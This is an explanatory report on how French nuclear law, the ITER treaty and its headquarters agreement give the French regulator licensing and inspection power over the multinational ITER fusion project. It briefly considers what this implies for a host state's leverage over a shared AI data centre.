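# The French nuclear regulator's licensing authority over ITER, and what it implies for a multinational AI compute site

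## ITER, its seven members and the French nuclear regulator

ITER is an experimental fusion reactor under construction at Saint-Paul-lez-Durance, about 40 kilometres north-east of Aix-en-Provence in southern France. The seven members building it are China, the European Union, India, Japan, South Korea, Russia and the United States. They signed a treaty, the ITER Agreement, in Paris on 21 November 2006. The treaty set up the ITER Organization, an international body that owns the reactor and is its nuclear operator under French law.

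The reactor will generate no electricity. Its builders want to show that a fusion reaction can give out far more heat than it takes to keep the reaction going. World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026) gives the target as 500 megawatts of fusion power for at least 400 seconds from 50 megawatts of heating. That tenfold gain excludes the electricity that the rest of the plant will draw, perhaps another 300 megawatts. Construction began in 2010. The members first hoped to produce a plasma in 2018, then in 2025. The plan that the organisation announced in June 2024 puts the first fusion experiments, without tritium, in 2035.

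### Fusion, tritium and the vacuum vessel

Fusion joins two light atomic nuclei into a heavier one and releases energy in the process. Nuclei carry positive charge and repel each other, so they fuse in useful numbers only when they are extremely hot. ITER will use two heavy forms of hydrogen that fuse comparatively easily: deuterium, whose nucleus holds one proton and one neutron, and tritium, which has one proton and two neutrons. In ITER Organization's *Rapport d'information 2025 sur la sûreté nucléaire et radioprotection du site ITER*, the annual safety report that French law requires of the operator, the reaction appears in this form:

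²H + ³H → ⁴He (3.5 MeV) + n (14 MeV)

The products are a helium nucleus and a free neutron, and the figures in brackets are their energies in millions of electronvolts.

ITER's fuel must reach more than 100 million degrees Celsius at the centre. At that temperature it is a plasma, a gas whose electrons have separated from their nuclei, and it must not touch the chamber walls. ITER is a tokamak, a ring-shaped chamber surrounded by coils whose magnetic field holds the charged particles away from the walls.

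The neutron has no charge, so the magnets do not confine it. It carries four-fifths of the energy of each reaction into the surrounding structure. At 500 megawatts, the reactions produce roughly 1.8 × 10²⁰ neutrons every second. Some of the atoms they strike become radioactive, a process called activation, and people can no longer enter the machine to make repairs. The ITER Organization is therefore developing remotely operated equipment to cut, weld, inspect and collect dust inside the chamber.

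Tritium is a hazard before any fusion takes place. It is radioactive, with a half-life of a little over twelve years. Because it is a form of hydrogen, it can seep through metal and form radioactive water, which the body absorbs like any other water. ASNR, the French nuclear safety authority, cites the large quantities of tritium, the intense neutron flux and the activated materials as serious radiation protection concerns at ITER, and expects the waste to be difficult to manage during operation and dismantling. ITER could release tritium or activated dust, or expose someone working on the site to a harmful dose. It cannot have the runaway chain reaction that designers of ordinary nuclear power stations guard against, because a disturbed plasma goes out.

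The first barrier against such a release is the vacuum vessel, the steel chamber that holds the plasma. Welders will join its nine wedge-shaped sectors, each more than 14 metres high and weighing about 440 tonnes, into a ring 19.4 metres across. The finished vessel will weigh around 5,200 tonnes, or 8,500 with its internal components.

Before a sector goes into the reactor pit, workers fit it with a thermal shield and two of the magnet coils. The shield's actively cooled, silver-coated panels help keep heat away from the superconducting magnets, which operate at minus 269 degrees Celsius. Sector, shield and coils together make a sector module of about 1,100 tonnes. Installing the sixth module, in July 2026, took 30 hours and more than 100 people. The seventh followed on 25 and 26 November, and the last two should be in place by the second quarter of 2027, according to Xinhua's *세계 최대 '인공태양'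 건설 '착착'...내년 2분기 토카막 모듈 설치 완료 예정* (2026). The modules are still separate once installed, and the ITER Organization may start joining them into one vessel only when ASNR has authorised it.

### Seven members who pay in parts

Europe bears 45.6% of the construction cost and each of the other six members bears 9.1%. Members make about nine-tenths of their contributions in kind, by delivering finished components, systems or buildings instead of money. According to the ITER Organization's *ITER Members*, they do this because each member wants its own scientists and manufacturers to learn by making parts of ITER, so that they are ready for the next step, a prototype power reactor. Every member receives all the scientific results and intellectual property the project generates, whatever its share of the cost.

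The vacuum vessel shows how dividing manufacturing among ITER's members affects construction. Europe was originally to make seven of the nine sectors and South Korea two, but in 2016 Korea took over two of Europe's. Ansaldo Nucleare, Westinghouse and Walter Tosto completed the last of Europe's remaining five only in October 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). The sectors therefore come from two supply chains on two continents, but they must form a single ring and fit together closely enough for automated welding tools to run along the joints. The United States has supplied the large magnet at the centre of the ring.

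Each member has a domestic agency for this work, which has its own staff and budget and signs the contracts with manufacturers. The ITER Organization specifies the parts it needs, then has to accept them, assemble them and qualify them for use. It therefore does not pay the manufacturers for most of its own reactor, but it must satisfy the French regulator that the reactor is safe. It employed 1,311 people directly at the end of 2025, and about 6,000 people in all worked on the site during that year.

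ITER's membership has been stable. Russia is still a member despite European Union sanctions, as Euronews' *Europe has cut ties with Russia* (September 2026) describes. Britain, which took part through Europe, dropped out after Brexit. Switzerland, which also takes part through Europe, returned to the European domestic agency in January 2026. Under Article 26 of the treaty, which the EU printed in its Official Journal (*Agreement on the Establishment of the ITER International Fusion Energy Organization*, 2006), a party may withdraw once the treaty has been in force for ten years, but it still owes its contribution to the construction cost. Europe, as the host, may not withdraw.

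### The Council, the Director-General and the two hosts

The members run the project through the ITER Council, which meets at least twice a year. Each member may send up to four representatives. The Council appoints the Director-General, sets the total budget, approves the annual budget and admits new members. The largest decisions need unanimity, including the choice of Director-General, the total budget, any change to the cost shares and any waiver of the organisation's legal immunity. On most other questions, the members try for consensus and, if they fail, hold a vote weighted to reflect their contributions.

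The Director-General, currently Pietro Barabaschi, runs the organisation day to day as its chief executive. The Council appoints the Director-General for five years and may extend the term once by up to five more. The Director-General is personally responsible for safety, including obtaining the permits and licences the reactor needs. Neither the Director-General nor the staff may take instructions from any government. The treaty makes this rule subject only to Article 14, which requires the organisation to observe French law on nuclear safety and licensing.

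The ITER treaty distinguishes between the Host Party and the Host State. The Host Party is Euratom, the European Atomic Energy Community, through which the European Union belongs to ITER. The Host State is France. Euratom signed the treaty, sits on the Council and must provide the site support the project requires. France did not sign the treaty and has no Council seat of its own. Because it is not a party, it concluded a separate Headquarters Agreement with the ITER Organization in November 2007, which gave the organisation its privileges and immunities on French soil, as the ITER Organization explains.

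In practice, the roles of Euratom (the Host Party) and France overlap. The European Commission chose a French public body, the atomic energy commission CEA, to provide the site support on Europe's behalf. The distinction still affects who can stop which actions. Council decisions on matters under Article 14 need the Host Party's agreement, so Euratom holds the special vote on the Council. The laws that Article 14 refers to are French, and French officials apply them.

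France also has a long-term interest that the other members lack. After the final experiments, the ITER Organization has up to five years to bring the reactor into a condition agreed with France. It then hands France the installation and a fund for dismantling it. After that, France is responsible for whatever is left in the activated steel, and the ITER Organization has no further liability unless the two have agreed otherwise.

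### The regulator

A law of 13 June 2006 set up the Autorité de sûreté nucléaire (ASN) as an "independent administrative authority" under French law, to oversee civil nuclear activities on behalf of the state, according to ASN's *Autorité de sûreté nucléaire*. ASN made the decisions, but a separate institute, IRSN, did much of the technical study behind them. On 1 January 2025 the two merged into a new authority, ASNR, under a law that parliament passed in May 2024. Older events at ITER therefore involve ASN and recent ones ASNR, but the regulator's role towards the project is the same.

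Five commissioners head the authority and take its most important decisions. The President of the Republic appoints three of them, including the chairman, and the presidents of the two houses of parliament appoint one each. They serve full time for a single six-year term. According to ASNR, they take no instructions from the government or anyone else and can be removed only in exceptional circumstances. ASN listed the circumstances that applied under the old authority's rules. The commissioners had to establish incapacity or resignation by majority vote, and the President could dismiss a member for a serious breach of duty.

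ASNR has 2,085 staff, including 325 inspectors, and an annual budget of 380 million euros, according to *Une nouvelle autorité pour la sûreté nucléaire et la radioprotection* (Durliat, 2025), a presentation to a local audience by the head of ASNR's Lyon division. Durliat also explained that the government issues decrees and ministerial orders, on which ASNR gives an opinion, while ASNR makes technical regulatory decisions itself.

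The merger put the people who assess an operator's safety file in the same organisation as the people who rule on it. Legislators evidently saw a risk in this. The bill adopted by the Sénat, the upper house, required a commission on ethics and internal rules to keep the two groups distinct in any given case. The final law obliges the authority to publish the results of its expert assessments, normally at the same time as the decisions they support, so outsiders can see when the commissioners have departed from the technical advice. In a hearing published by the Assemblée nationale, the authority's chairman, Pierre-Marie Abadie, told parliament's office for science and technology that the office's continued scrutiny helps to guarantee the authority's independence.

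ASNR is part of the French state, but the government cannot dictate its decisions on individual cases. It could not order the commissioners to grant a quick approval it had promised its ITER partners, or to refuse one in order to put pressure on a partner. ASNR is less independent of the French state as a whole. The President picks the majority of the commissioners, and parliament, which wrote the authority's statute, reorganised it in 2024 through a law whose declared aim was to help revive the nuclear industry.

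In January 2022 this regulator, then still ASN, refused to let the assembly of ITER's core begin. The members, which by the ITER Organization's count represent half of the world's population and 73% of its economic output, had no vote on the decision. The episode matters outside fusion because several governments and authors have proposed multinational AI projects, in which states would jointly own the data centres that train or run the most capable models. Every such centre would stand on some state's territory and need that state's permits, electricity and roads. ITER shows that a host's regulator can stop work on a multinational project. It is less clear whether this power gives the host control over the project, and whether a state hosting a shared AI data centre would be in the same position as France.

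## How an international organisation came under French nuclear law

States usually promise not to subject an international organisation to their courts and officials, and the ITER Organization has that promise from its members and from France. Without an exception, the promise might have kept the French regulator out altogether. ASNR has authority over the reactor because the members wrote an exception into the treaty, and France then turned it into working rules in a separate agreement.

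### What immunity protects

If an organisation has immunity from jurisdiction, national courts cannot hear a case against it. If it also has immunity from execution, nobody can enforce a judgment against it, for instance by freezing its bank account or seizing its equipment. Immunity from administrative constraint stops officials from coercing it without going through a court. Inviolability means that the host state's police, tax officers and inspectors may not enter its premises or search its archives without its consent.

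The ITER Organization has all of these protections under its *Agreement on the privileges and immunities*, a second treaty that six of the seven members signed on the same day as the first. The United States did not join it and protects the organisation under its own statute on international organisations, as the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Decision* (2006) explains. The few exceptions cover road accidents, arbitration awards on contracts, and deductions from a staff member's salary to pay a debt.

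Hosts grant such protection to keep the organisation independent of them. Grammatico-Vidal, in *The International Thermonuclear Experimental Reactor (ITER) International Organisation* (2009), cites a 1972 United Nations memorandum for the argument that the members are legally equal and that, without immunities, the host would dominate the others. The memorandum concerned tax, since a host that taxed the organisation would be taking money from its partners. The same reasoning applies to a host whose courts could freeze the common budget or whose police could read the common files. Grammatico-Vidal was head legal adviser at Agence ITER France, the French agency responsible for preparing the site, so she writes as an insider on the host's side.

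These protections apply to the organisation and its people, and Grammatico-Vidal stresses that they do not create a special territory with its own legislation. The staff of the ITER Organization, including people seconded by its members, have immunity for their official acts. Most people who work at the site, such as a welder employed by a contractor, do not have this immunity, and ordinary French law applies to them as it would elsewhere in France.

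### Article 14 and the duty to comply

An international organisation normally follows its founding treaty and international law. The host state's domestic law applies to it only where the treaty provides for this or the organisation has agreed to it by contract. ITER's treaty provides for it in Article 14, a single sentence that requires the ITER Organization to observe the "applicable national laws and regulations of the Host State" in seven fields: nuclear safety, radiation protection, nuclear substances, licensing, the health and safety of workers and the public, the environment, and protection against malicious acts.

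Much of French law lies outside those fields. According to the ITER Organization's *Settlement of disputes*, staff take employment grievances to the tribunal of the International Labour Organization and contractors take disputes with ITER to arbitration, so French courts hear neither kind of case.

The European Commission, which negotiated for Euratom, presented Article 14 as a consequence of ITER's classification under French law. ITER would be a basic nuclear installation (*installation nucléaire de base*), a class of nuclear site that needs a government decree and that the regulator supervises. The Commission reasoned that because this classification affects safety and licensing, the organisation had to observe French law in those areas. The other members agreed to this when they accepted the site.

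The seven parties also accepted French law as France might later change it, since Article 14 has no cut-off date. They closed their negotiations on 1 April 2006. Ten weeks later, on 13 June, France adopted the law that set up ASN and rebuilt its system of nuclear regulation. ITER's design, construction, operation and dismantling all fall under that law. The later agreement between France and the ITER Organization refers to the "competent" French authorities without naming ASN, so France could merge the regulator into ASNR in 2025 without reopening the agreement.

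Article 14 would achieve little if the organisation could invoke its immunity against every demand. Two paragraphs of Article 12 address this in different ways. Article 12(4) provides that the immunities do not diminish or affect the duty to comply with the laws covered by Article 14. That duty is permanent, requires no waiver of immunity, and binds the organisation, the Director-General and the staff.

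Article 12(3) sets the conditions for waiving immunity in a particular case. The competent authority must judge that immunity would impede the course of justice and that waiving it would not defeat the purpose for which the members granted it. To waive the immunity of the organisation, the Director-General or the staff, the Council must also find that doing so would not be contrary to the interests of the organisation and its members. Grammatico-Vidal explains that the treaty needed this clause because an international organisation's immunity is absolute unless the organisation expressly renounces it, and no domestic law can provide otherwise.

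The Council must agree unanimously to waive the ITER Organization's immunity, so a French prosecutor could take the organisation to court only with the consent of all seven members. Under the treaty, ITER must obey French nuclear law, but the members decide case by case whether a French court may act if it does not.

The host has a further safeguard in the Council, where decisions relating to Article 14, which covers compliance with French safety law, need Euratom's agreement. Under the voting rules that the Commission described in 2006, Euratom has three votes during construction, each of the six other members has one, and a decision needs six votes. Without that safeguard, the other members could outvote Euratom on safety compliance if they all agreed, as they can on ordinary Council business.

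### Why France needed an agreement of its own

The French parliament never ratified the ITER Agreement as a French treaty because Euratom signed both treaties for Europe. In a report to the Sénat, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des Affaires étrangères*, Pintat (2008) notes that the upper house had examined the agreement only as a proposal for a decision by the Council of the European Union.

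This left a gap in the organisation's protection. Euratom had decided to apply both treaties provisionally from November 2006, but Grammatico-Vidal writes that it was unclear whether Euratom's signature alone could commit a member state on such a matter, or give the commitment effect in French law. French courts disregard an immunity that has not properly become part of French law. Until this was settled, someone suing the ITER Organization in a French court could have argued that it had no immunity there.

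Article 12(7) of the ITER Agreement had already called for a headquarters agreement between the organisation and the host state. They signed it on 7 November 2007, parliament approved it in February 2008, and it took effect on 9 April 2008. Article 55 of the French constitution ranks such treaties above ordinary statutes, so the immunities had a firm basis in French law.

The agreement, published in *Décret no 2008-334 du 11 avril 2008* (Journal officiel de la République française, 2008), grants the immunities in Articles 3 and 4 and repeats in Article 16 that they do not weaken the duty to comply with French rules on nuclear safety and related fields. An annex with the same legal force sets out how the organisation and the French authorities are to work together. Pintat regarded the immunities as standard for an agreement of this type and the emphasis on safety as unusual.

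### How inspectors get past inviolability

A safety regulator has to inspect the installation, but inviolability allows the organisation to refuse entry. The Headquarters Agreement resolves this by having the Director-General consent to entry in advance.

The French authorities and the Director-General agree periodic programmes that fix a minimum and a maximum number of inspections, announced and unannounced. For nuclear safety, the agreement initially set a minimum of five and a maximum of ten a year, and allowed the French side to propose new figures after the first twelve months. Birraux (2008), in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires étrangères*, a report to the Assemblée nationale, links the minimum to ITER being both a scientific experiment and a nuclear reactor. The agreement treats the Director-General as having consented to entry for any inspection under an agreed programme.

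The French authorities can inspect more often than the maximum suggests, because it excludes inspections that the Director-General requests and those that follow from an anomaly. The authorities themselves determine whether there is an anomaly. Once they find one, the agreement presumes consent until both sides agree that the organisation has carried out every corrective measure. It also presumes consent in a fire or similar emergency. For any other visit, French officials need the Director-General's permission beforehand.

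Inspectors send their findings to the Director-General in writing, as observations or requests, and the organisation must take any corrective measures required and report them back. Regardless of any inspection, the annex also requires the organisation to report without delay any incident that affects safety or could expose people to significant radiation, and to hand over radiation measurements on request. It also allows French officials to take samples and run their own tests.

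Labour inspectors needed a separate arrangement, because the annex left the details of their visits to a later protocol. The research minister and the Director-General agreed the protocol in an exchange of letters in January 2009, and the French parliament approved it in April 2010, as the ITER Organization records. Under the Sénat's *Protocole additionnel, sous forme d’échange de lettres, à l’Accord de siège* (2009), the two sides agree a programme of visits each year, and inspectors may also come after a particular event. A representative of the Director-General accompanies them. They can interview anyone who works at the site and see the health and safety records required by French law that are on a list they draw up with the Director-General. On radiation protection, they must work jointly or in close coordination with the radiation inspectors.

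Either side can end the labour protocol with six months' notice. Doing so would remove the agreed procedure for visits, but the organisation would still have to obey French law on safety at work, because that duty comes from Article 14.

### If ITER refused an order

If ASNR told the ITER Organization to stop an operation and the Director-General declined, the organisation would be in breach of Article 14 and of the Headquarters Agreement. France's options would be much less clear, because the organisation's duty to obey does not necessarily give France the power to enforce it.

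Under Article 12 of the annex, the French authorities first notify the organisation of the corrective measures they think necessary and set a deadline. If the two sides find no solution by then, the authorities may "take or impose" (*prendre ou imposer*) any protective measure, including, in an urgent case, an order to suspend the installation's operation. If the danger is serious and imminent, they can skip the notice and the deadline.

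If ITER also ignored the suspension order, France would have difficulty enforcing it, because Article 4 of the same agreement makes the organisation immune from any form of administrative constraint. The agreement allows this immunity to be waived in connection with vehicle accidents and certain arbitration awards, but the waiver provision does not mention nuclear safety.

A lawyer for France would answer that the annex is part of the agreement, and that a specific power to deal with nuclear danger must prevail over a general immunity, because otherwise the power would have no point. The wording supports this argument, since "impose" means giving the organisation an order, while "take" suggests that French officials may also act themselves. A lawyer for ITER would reply that Article 4 lists its exceptions, and that the drafters had nuclear safety in mind and could have added another. Article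 16 preserves the duty to comply but does not mention force.

The French reading is the stronger one in an emergency. It is hard to believe that the parties gave France the power to act without delay against an imminent danger but left the organisation free to ignore it. The case for the French reading is weaker in a slow technical disagreement, such as one over the quality of a weld. France could still impose protective measures once its deadline had passed, but the annex mentions suspension only for urgent cases, and physical intervention is much harder to justify when nobody is in danger.

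The regulator could expect little help from the courts. A French judge could not hear a case against the organisation without a waiver of its immunity, and could not have its property seized to collect a fine. Staff have immunity for acts in the course of their duties, and the Director-General has the status of a head of a diplomatic mission. These protections would hinder every penalty in French law for nuclear operators who disobey the regulator.

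Article 19 of the Headquarters Agreement lets either side take a dispute about the agreement to arbitration if negotiation fails. No clause suspends a French measure in the meantime, so ITER would have to comply while the dispute continued. An award in France's favour on nuclear safety would bind the organisation in law, but France could not readily enforce it, because the exception to immunity for arbitration awards covers only those made under Article 23 of the privileges treaty, which concerns written contracts.

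France does have means that require no seizure of ITER's property:

- **Contractors.** The companies that assemble the reactor, and their employees, have no immunity. If French law forbids them to do a piece of work, the state can use its ordinary powers against them.
- **Radioactive material.** The organisation must seek French authorisation for transporting it, so France could prevent tritium from reaching the site.
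- **Imports.** ITER's goods are exempt from import bans, except where a ban is consistent with the laws covered by Article 14.
- **Permits.** The regulator can decline to authorise the next stage of the project.

All of these are better suited to stopping ITER than to making it do something. If France wanted the organisation to repair a component or remove material from a building, withholding a permit would put pressure on it but would not get the work done. And if the organisation chose to continue with its own staff and the equipment already on site, France's power to intervene would again depend on which of the two readings of Article 12 is right.

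It is hard to imagine matters going that far. An organisation that openly defied the regulator would need the support, or at least the tolerance, of a Council on which Euratom sits, and it would still depend on French contractors, roads and future permits. In practice, that dependence and the treaty duty give the regulator's orders their force. Its power to enforce them by coercion is doubtful except in an emergency.

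### Disputes, liability and who inherits the site

The members have weaker remedies against each other than France has against the organisation. Under Article 25 of the ITER Agreement, parties to a dispute must consult and may then ask the chair of the Council to mediate. The chair calls a meeting within thirty days, concludes it within a further sixty and recommends a solution. The dispute goes to arbitration only if both sides agree. A member that thought French safety demands unreasonable could not force the question before a tribunal under this article, and could not use the article against France at all, because France is not a party to the ITER Agreement. The ITER Organization could take France to arbitration under the Headquarters Agreement, but an individual member could not.

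Any member except Euratom can withdraw from ITER. Withdrawal takes effect at the end of the financial year after the one in which the member gives notice, and a member that leaves while the reactor is operating must pay its share of the dismantling costs. France has power over the project as its host, but it is similarly bound to stay, because the Headquarters Agreement lasts as long as the ITER Agreement and has no clause that lets either side leave early.

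The ITER Agreement's expiry date may give every member, including France as host, some leverage. The Agreement runs for 35 years, from October 2007 to October 2042, and reserves the last five for deactivation unless France agrees to a shorter period. On the current schedule, the first fusion experiments come in 2035, which leaves only about two years for experiments before deactivation must begin. The Council can extend the Agreement by up to ten years, but it must decide unanimously and at least six years before expiry, by October 2036.

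People living near ITER have less favourable liability rules than people living near an ordinary nuclear power station. The 1960 Paris Convention makes a power station's operator pay for nuclear damage, up to a limit, without proof of fault, and requires it to carry insurance or another financial guarantee. Grammatico-Vidal found that, as of 2009, the convention did not cover ITER, because it defines nuclear fuel as fissionable uranium or plutonium and a fusion reactor uses neither. Compensation therefore depended on Article 15 of the ITER Agreement, which requires the organisation to compensate for damage it causes to the extent that it is legally liable, and requires the Council to approve the compensation arrangements unanimously.

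Article 15 expressly does not waive the organisation's immunity. If compensation exceeded the organisation's budget and insurance, the members would consult about raising more money, which again takes a unanimous vote, and membership alone does not make them liable for its debts. A resident of the Durance valley with a claim for damage could therefore face an operator that French courts may not judge and seven members that owe nothing directly. Some of the pressure to compensate would presumably fall on France, which gives the French state its own reason to want strict regulation before an accident, whatever it thinks of the project's timetable.

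France also inherits the site. During operation, the members pay into a dismantling fund. Europe contributes 34%, Japan and the United States 13% each, and the other four members 10% each. Pintat gives the expected total as 565 million euros at 2005 values. When France takes over the reactor and the fund, it also assumes the risk that the money will not be enough.

The annex is meant to divide that risk fairly up to the handover. The ITER Organization pays if dismantling becomes more expensive because the research programme, design or schedule has changed, the reactor is more radioactive than expected, or international standards have become stricter. France pays if the increase comes from a change in its own rules on dismantling and waste, or from anything else it imposes. France therefore bears the cost when its own regulatory decisions make dismantling more expensive, but the Headquarters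 Agreement has no equivalent rule for construction. When the regulator asks for another analysis or a thicker wall while the reactor is being built, the project and its members pay, and France pays only its part of the European share.

### Other ways to govern a shared facility

ITER is the first basic nuclear installation in France with an international organisation as its operator. Other shared or comparable machines have operated without this combination. Grammatico-Vidal's comparison of the arrangements as of 2009 shows what is lost under each.

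Fusion machines do not automatically fall under nuclear law. JET, the European tokamak at Culham in England, and Tore Supra, a French tokamak at Cadarache beside the ITER site, both came under industrial environmental law. Grammatico-Vidal suggests that this may be because countries draw up their lists of nuclear installations differently, or because a machine holds too little radioactivity to reach the threshold. Whether a nuclear regulator can stop a fusion project therefore depends partly on how the host country chooses to classify it.

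The Institut Laue-Langevin in Grenoble runs a research reactor that is classed as a basic nuclear installation. France and Germany created the institute in 1967, and Britain joined in the 1970s. Its partners are national research bodies, and it is legally a non-commercial partnership without the status of an international organisation. The enforcement problem at ITER comes from that status, so the institute does not share it. However, the institute's foreign partners also lack the protection from the host country's courts and officials that ITER's members have.

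CERN, the particle physics laboratory on the border between France and Switzerland, is also an international organisation, but its accelerators are not basic nuclear installations and French law does not treat it as a nuclear operator. France still wanted assurance about radiation from CERN's largest machines. In an agreement of July 2000, CERN undertook to provide guarantees equivalent to those that French law requires of a basic nuclear installation. In November 2010, CERN and both host states signed a further agreement giving the French and Swiss authorities a joint role in checking radiation protection and safety.

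CERN's "equivalent guarantees" may demand as much of engineers as ITER's Article 14 does, but the two safety regimes differ in who can change them. CERN and its hosts negotiate theirs as parties to an agreement, and all of them must consent to any change. ITER's members have agreed to follow French law, which the French parliament, government and regulator can amend without consulting them.

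## What the licence consists of and who can change or suspend it

ITER's licence under French law consists of several documents that the French authorities have issued since 2012. The government authorised the installation and set its outer limits. The regulator sets the detailed conditions and decides when each stage of the work may begin. A member state that wants a change can therefore take some matters to a French minister but must take others to the regulator.

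### The application and the public inquiry

The ITER Organization first applied for a licence on 31 January 2008 and submitted a new version on 25 March 2010. The second application was 6,000 pages long, according to Modern Power Systems, and the organisation had updated it five times by the end of April 2011.

While ASN examined the file, the government collected advisory opinions from other bodies. The state's environmental authority gave its view in March 2011. A public inquiry ran from 15 June to 4 August that year, and the inquiry commission reported its conclusions. The government also heard from the local information commission (a forum of councillors, associations and unions), the prefect who represents the state in the region, and the European Commission.

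ASN used the examination to obtain commitments from the ITER Organization, which sent a long numbered series of them in November 2011. ASN replied in June 2012 with requests of its own. Neither letter was a licence condition at the time, but ASN later made many of the commitments and requests binding in *Décision no 2013-DC-0379 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 12 novembre 2013* (2013), which cites 31 of the commitments and 16 of the requests by number. ASN could also give ITER orders before the licence existed. In May 2011, two months after the accident at Fukushima, it required the organisation to reassess the safety of its planned installation.

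### The creation decree

The creation decree is the government's part of the licence. The ecology ministry sent ASN a draft on 23 October 2012. A week later, ASN's commissioners heard a representative of the local information commission and then the ITER Organization. On 6 November all five commissioners signed a favourable opinion, *Avis n°2012-AV-0172 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire du 6 novembre 2012* (2012). Prime Minister Jean-Marc Ayrault signed the decree on 9 November, and the ecology minister, Delphine Batho, countersigned it.

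Gilles Perrier, then head of ITER's safety and quality department, later wrote in *Tokamak assembly hold point* (2022) that ASN had "signed" the creation decree. He was explaining why ASN had just declined to let assembly proceed. His statement about the decree is wrong, since the only signatures in the Journal officiel's *Décret no 2012-1248 du 9 novembre 2012* (2012) are those of Ayrault and Batho, and a press release by ITER (2012) named the Prime Minister as the signatory at the time. This error obscures the division of powers. The government authorised ITER's creation in 2012, but it does not command ASN, which made the 2022 decision on assembly.

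The final decree also differs from the draft that ASN approved. In the draft, ITER's design, construction and operation were to "aim to limit" the consequences of certain accidents, such as a fire in the tritium building or a dust explosion in the vacuum vessel. The decree removes the words "aim to". The draft also allowed ASN to make commissioning conditional on proof that the detritiation system, which removes tritium from the air inside the buildings, works as well as expected. The decree obliges the operator to submit that proof before ASN authorises commissioning or the arrival of tritium. These changes are modest, but the government was free to make them after ASN had given its opinion.

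Most of the decree consists of limits and duties:

- The installation may hold at most 4 kilograms of tritium, about 1 kilogram of it in the vacuum vessel.
- Fusion power may not exceed 700 megawatts, against a target of 500.
- The electric current in the plasma may not exceed 15 million amperes unless the regulator agrees to more.
- The operator must keep radioactive and toxic substances confined, and must limit people's exposure to radiation, even after equipment failures, a fire or an earthquake.
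- Every ten years it must re-examine the safety of the whole installation.

The decree also requires ITER to be commissioned within 25 years of publication, by 10 November 2037. Commissioning here means the first plasma of pure deuterium. The first fusion experiments are due in 2035, which leaves a margin of about two years. ITER has been delayed by more than that before, and after another such delay the project would have to go back to the government, because the decree sets the date.

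### The regulator's binding requirements

The decree leaves most engineering questions open. ASN answered many of them a year later in decision 2013-DC-0379, using its power under Article L. 593-10 of the Environment Code to attach technical conditions to a licence. Four commissioners signed the decision on 12 November 2013. The ITER Organization had commented on a draft in July, and a three-week public consultation had then drawn no comments. ASN called the conditions a first set because the reassessment after Fukushima was still under way and construction was moving too fast to wait for it.

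The decision contains 68 requirements, numbered 174-01 to 174-68, and amendments have added two more. Some are design values. Engineers must size the vacuum vessel for a plasma current of 17 million amperes, two million more than the decree allows in operation. The detritiation system must remove at least 99% of the tritium in normal operation and at least 90% during a fire. Others are rules of conduct, such as the ban on moving more than one cask of radioactive components at a time. The organisation must also send a quarterly progress report listing the work it plans for the next six months and identifying any that would be hard to reverse. This gives the regulator notice of such work before it has to take a position on it.

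In its 2012 opinion, ASN advised that the future dismantling operator should be fully involved in the technical and financial choices that affect dismantling. A year later, ASN made this a condition of the licence, as requirement 174-66. The requirement gives the French operator that will take over the site a part in decisions about a machine that seven members are paying for. The ITER Organization still makes those decisions, but the operator's right to take part in them is more than an ability to say no.

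The best-known requirements are the hold points, stages of work that may not begin until the regulator agrees. ASN set three for construction. One (174-07) covers assembling the tokamak inside its outer casing, and was the subject of the January 2022 refusal. Another (174-08) covered building the cell for the neutral beam injectors, which heat the plasma. The third (174-09) covered pouring the concrete slab that carries the tokamak. ASN ruled on the slab in its *Décision n° 2014-DRC-028511 du 10 juillet 2014* (2014), and on the cell two years later.

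ASN can change its own requirements without a decree, and did so in *Décision no 2015-DC-0529* (2015) and again in August 2017. The amended requirements tie the deadlines for most of the outstanding safety files to stages of the project. For example, the safety analysis of the equipment in the tritium building is due two years before the first plasmas containing helium. When the project runs late, these deadlines move with it, so delay alone does not put the organisation in breach.

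The article numbers cited in the licence do not match current law. The decree and the 2013 decision both refer to a general decree of 2007 on nuclear installations. The Ministère de la Transition écologique et solidaire's *Décret no 2019-190 du 14 mars 2019* (2019) moved those rules into the Environment Code from 1 April 2019.

### What ITER still has to obtain

The creation decree authorised ITER's construction, but nuclear operation needs a series of further approvals. The table lists the main ones and the two decrees that will end the ITER Organization's role.

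| Step | Who decides | Source of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Joining the vacuum vessel sectors | ASNR must agree | Requirement 174-07 |
| First plasma, in hydrogen | ASNR has a year to comment on the file; if it makes no comment, ITER may proceed | Requirement 174-19 |
| Plasmas of hydrogen and helium | ASNR must agree | Requirement 174-20 |
| Receiving tritium before commissioning | ASNR must authorise it | Decree, Article 3 |
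| First deuterium plasma, which counts as commissioning | ASNR must authorise it | Decree, Articles 2 and 3 |
| First plasma of deuterium and tritium | ASNR must authorise it | Decree, Article 4 |
| Final shutdown and dismantling | Government, by decree | Decree, Article 7 |
| Transfer to the French dismantling operator | Government, by decree | Decree, Article 7 |

If ITER stays within the terms of its decree, the government has no formal role in any step between the first weld and the first use of tritium in a plasma. A minister who wanted to speed ITER up could do little more than offer the regulator more staff or ask parliament to change the law.

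The first hydrogen plasma is the only step in the table that ITER can proceed with if ASNR does not answer. The stakes are low at that stage, since ordinary hydrogen produces no significant fusion.

### How the decree changes: the site boundary

Article L. 593-14 of the Environment Code, as rewritten by *Loi TECV Titre VI Nucléaire*, the nuclear part of a 2015 energy law, requires a new government authorisation if an installation changes operator or undergoes a substantial modification. ITER could conceivably trigger this requirement by accident, because its creation decree treats a notable shortfall in the detritiation system's expected performance as a notable modification of the installation under the same article. It is uncertain how that clause applies now that the 2015 law has changed the article's wording from "notable" to "substantial".

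Changing the site's legal perimeter is a much smaller matter, but it also needs a decree, which the government issues under Article R. 593-48 after consulting the regulator. On 1 August 2025 the ITER Organization asked to extend the perimeter to include more of its own equipment, which handles non-radioactive construction effluent and rainwater runoff from the site. The economy minister sent ASNR a draft decree on 23 December 2025. ASNR's *Avis no 2026-AV-021 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection* (2026) is favourable and gives its reasoning in three short paragraphs. It is dated 10 February 2026 in its title and 2 February above the signatures. It is unclear whether the government has since issued the decree.

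The procedure is routine. In December 2025 ASNR had approved similar drafts for two other French installations (*Avis n° 2025-AV-018 de l'Autorité de sûreté nucléaire et de radioprotection*, 2025). At ITER it has an odd result: rainwater equipment needs a government decree, while assembling the reactor's core needs only the regulator's agreement. Who decides depends on which document contains the rule, and has little to do with how much is at stake.

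The ministry responsible has also changed. The ecology minister put forward the creation decree in 2012, but it was the economy minister, who is also responsible for industrial and energy policy, who requested an opinion in 2025. The government's role in ITER's licence now belongs to a ministry with an interest in nuclear projects succeeding.

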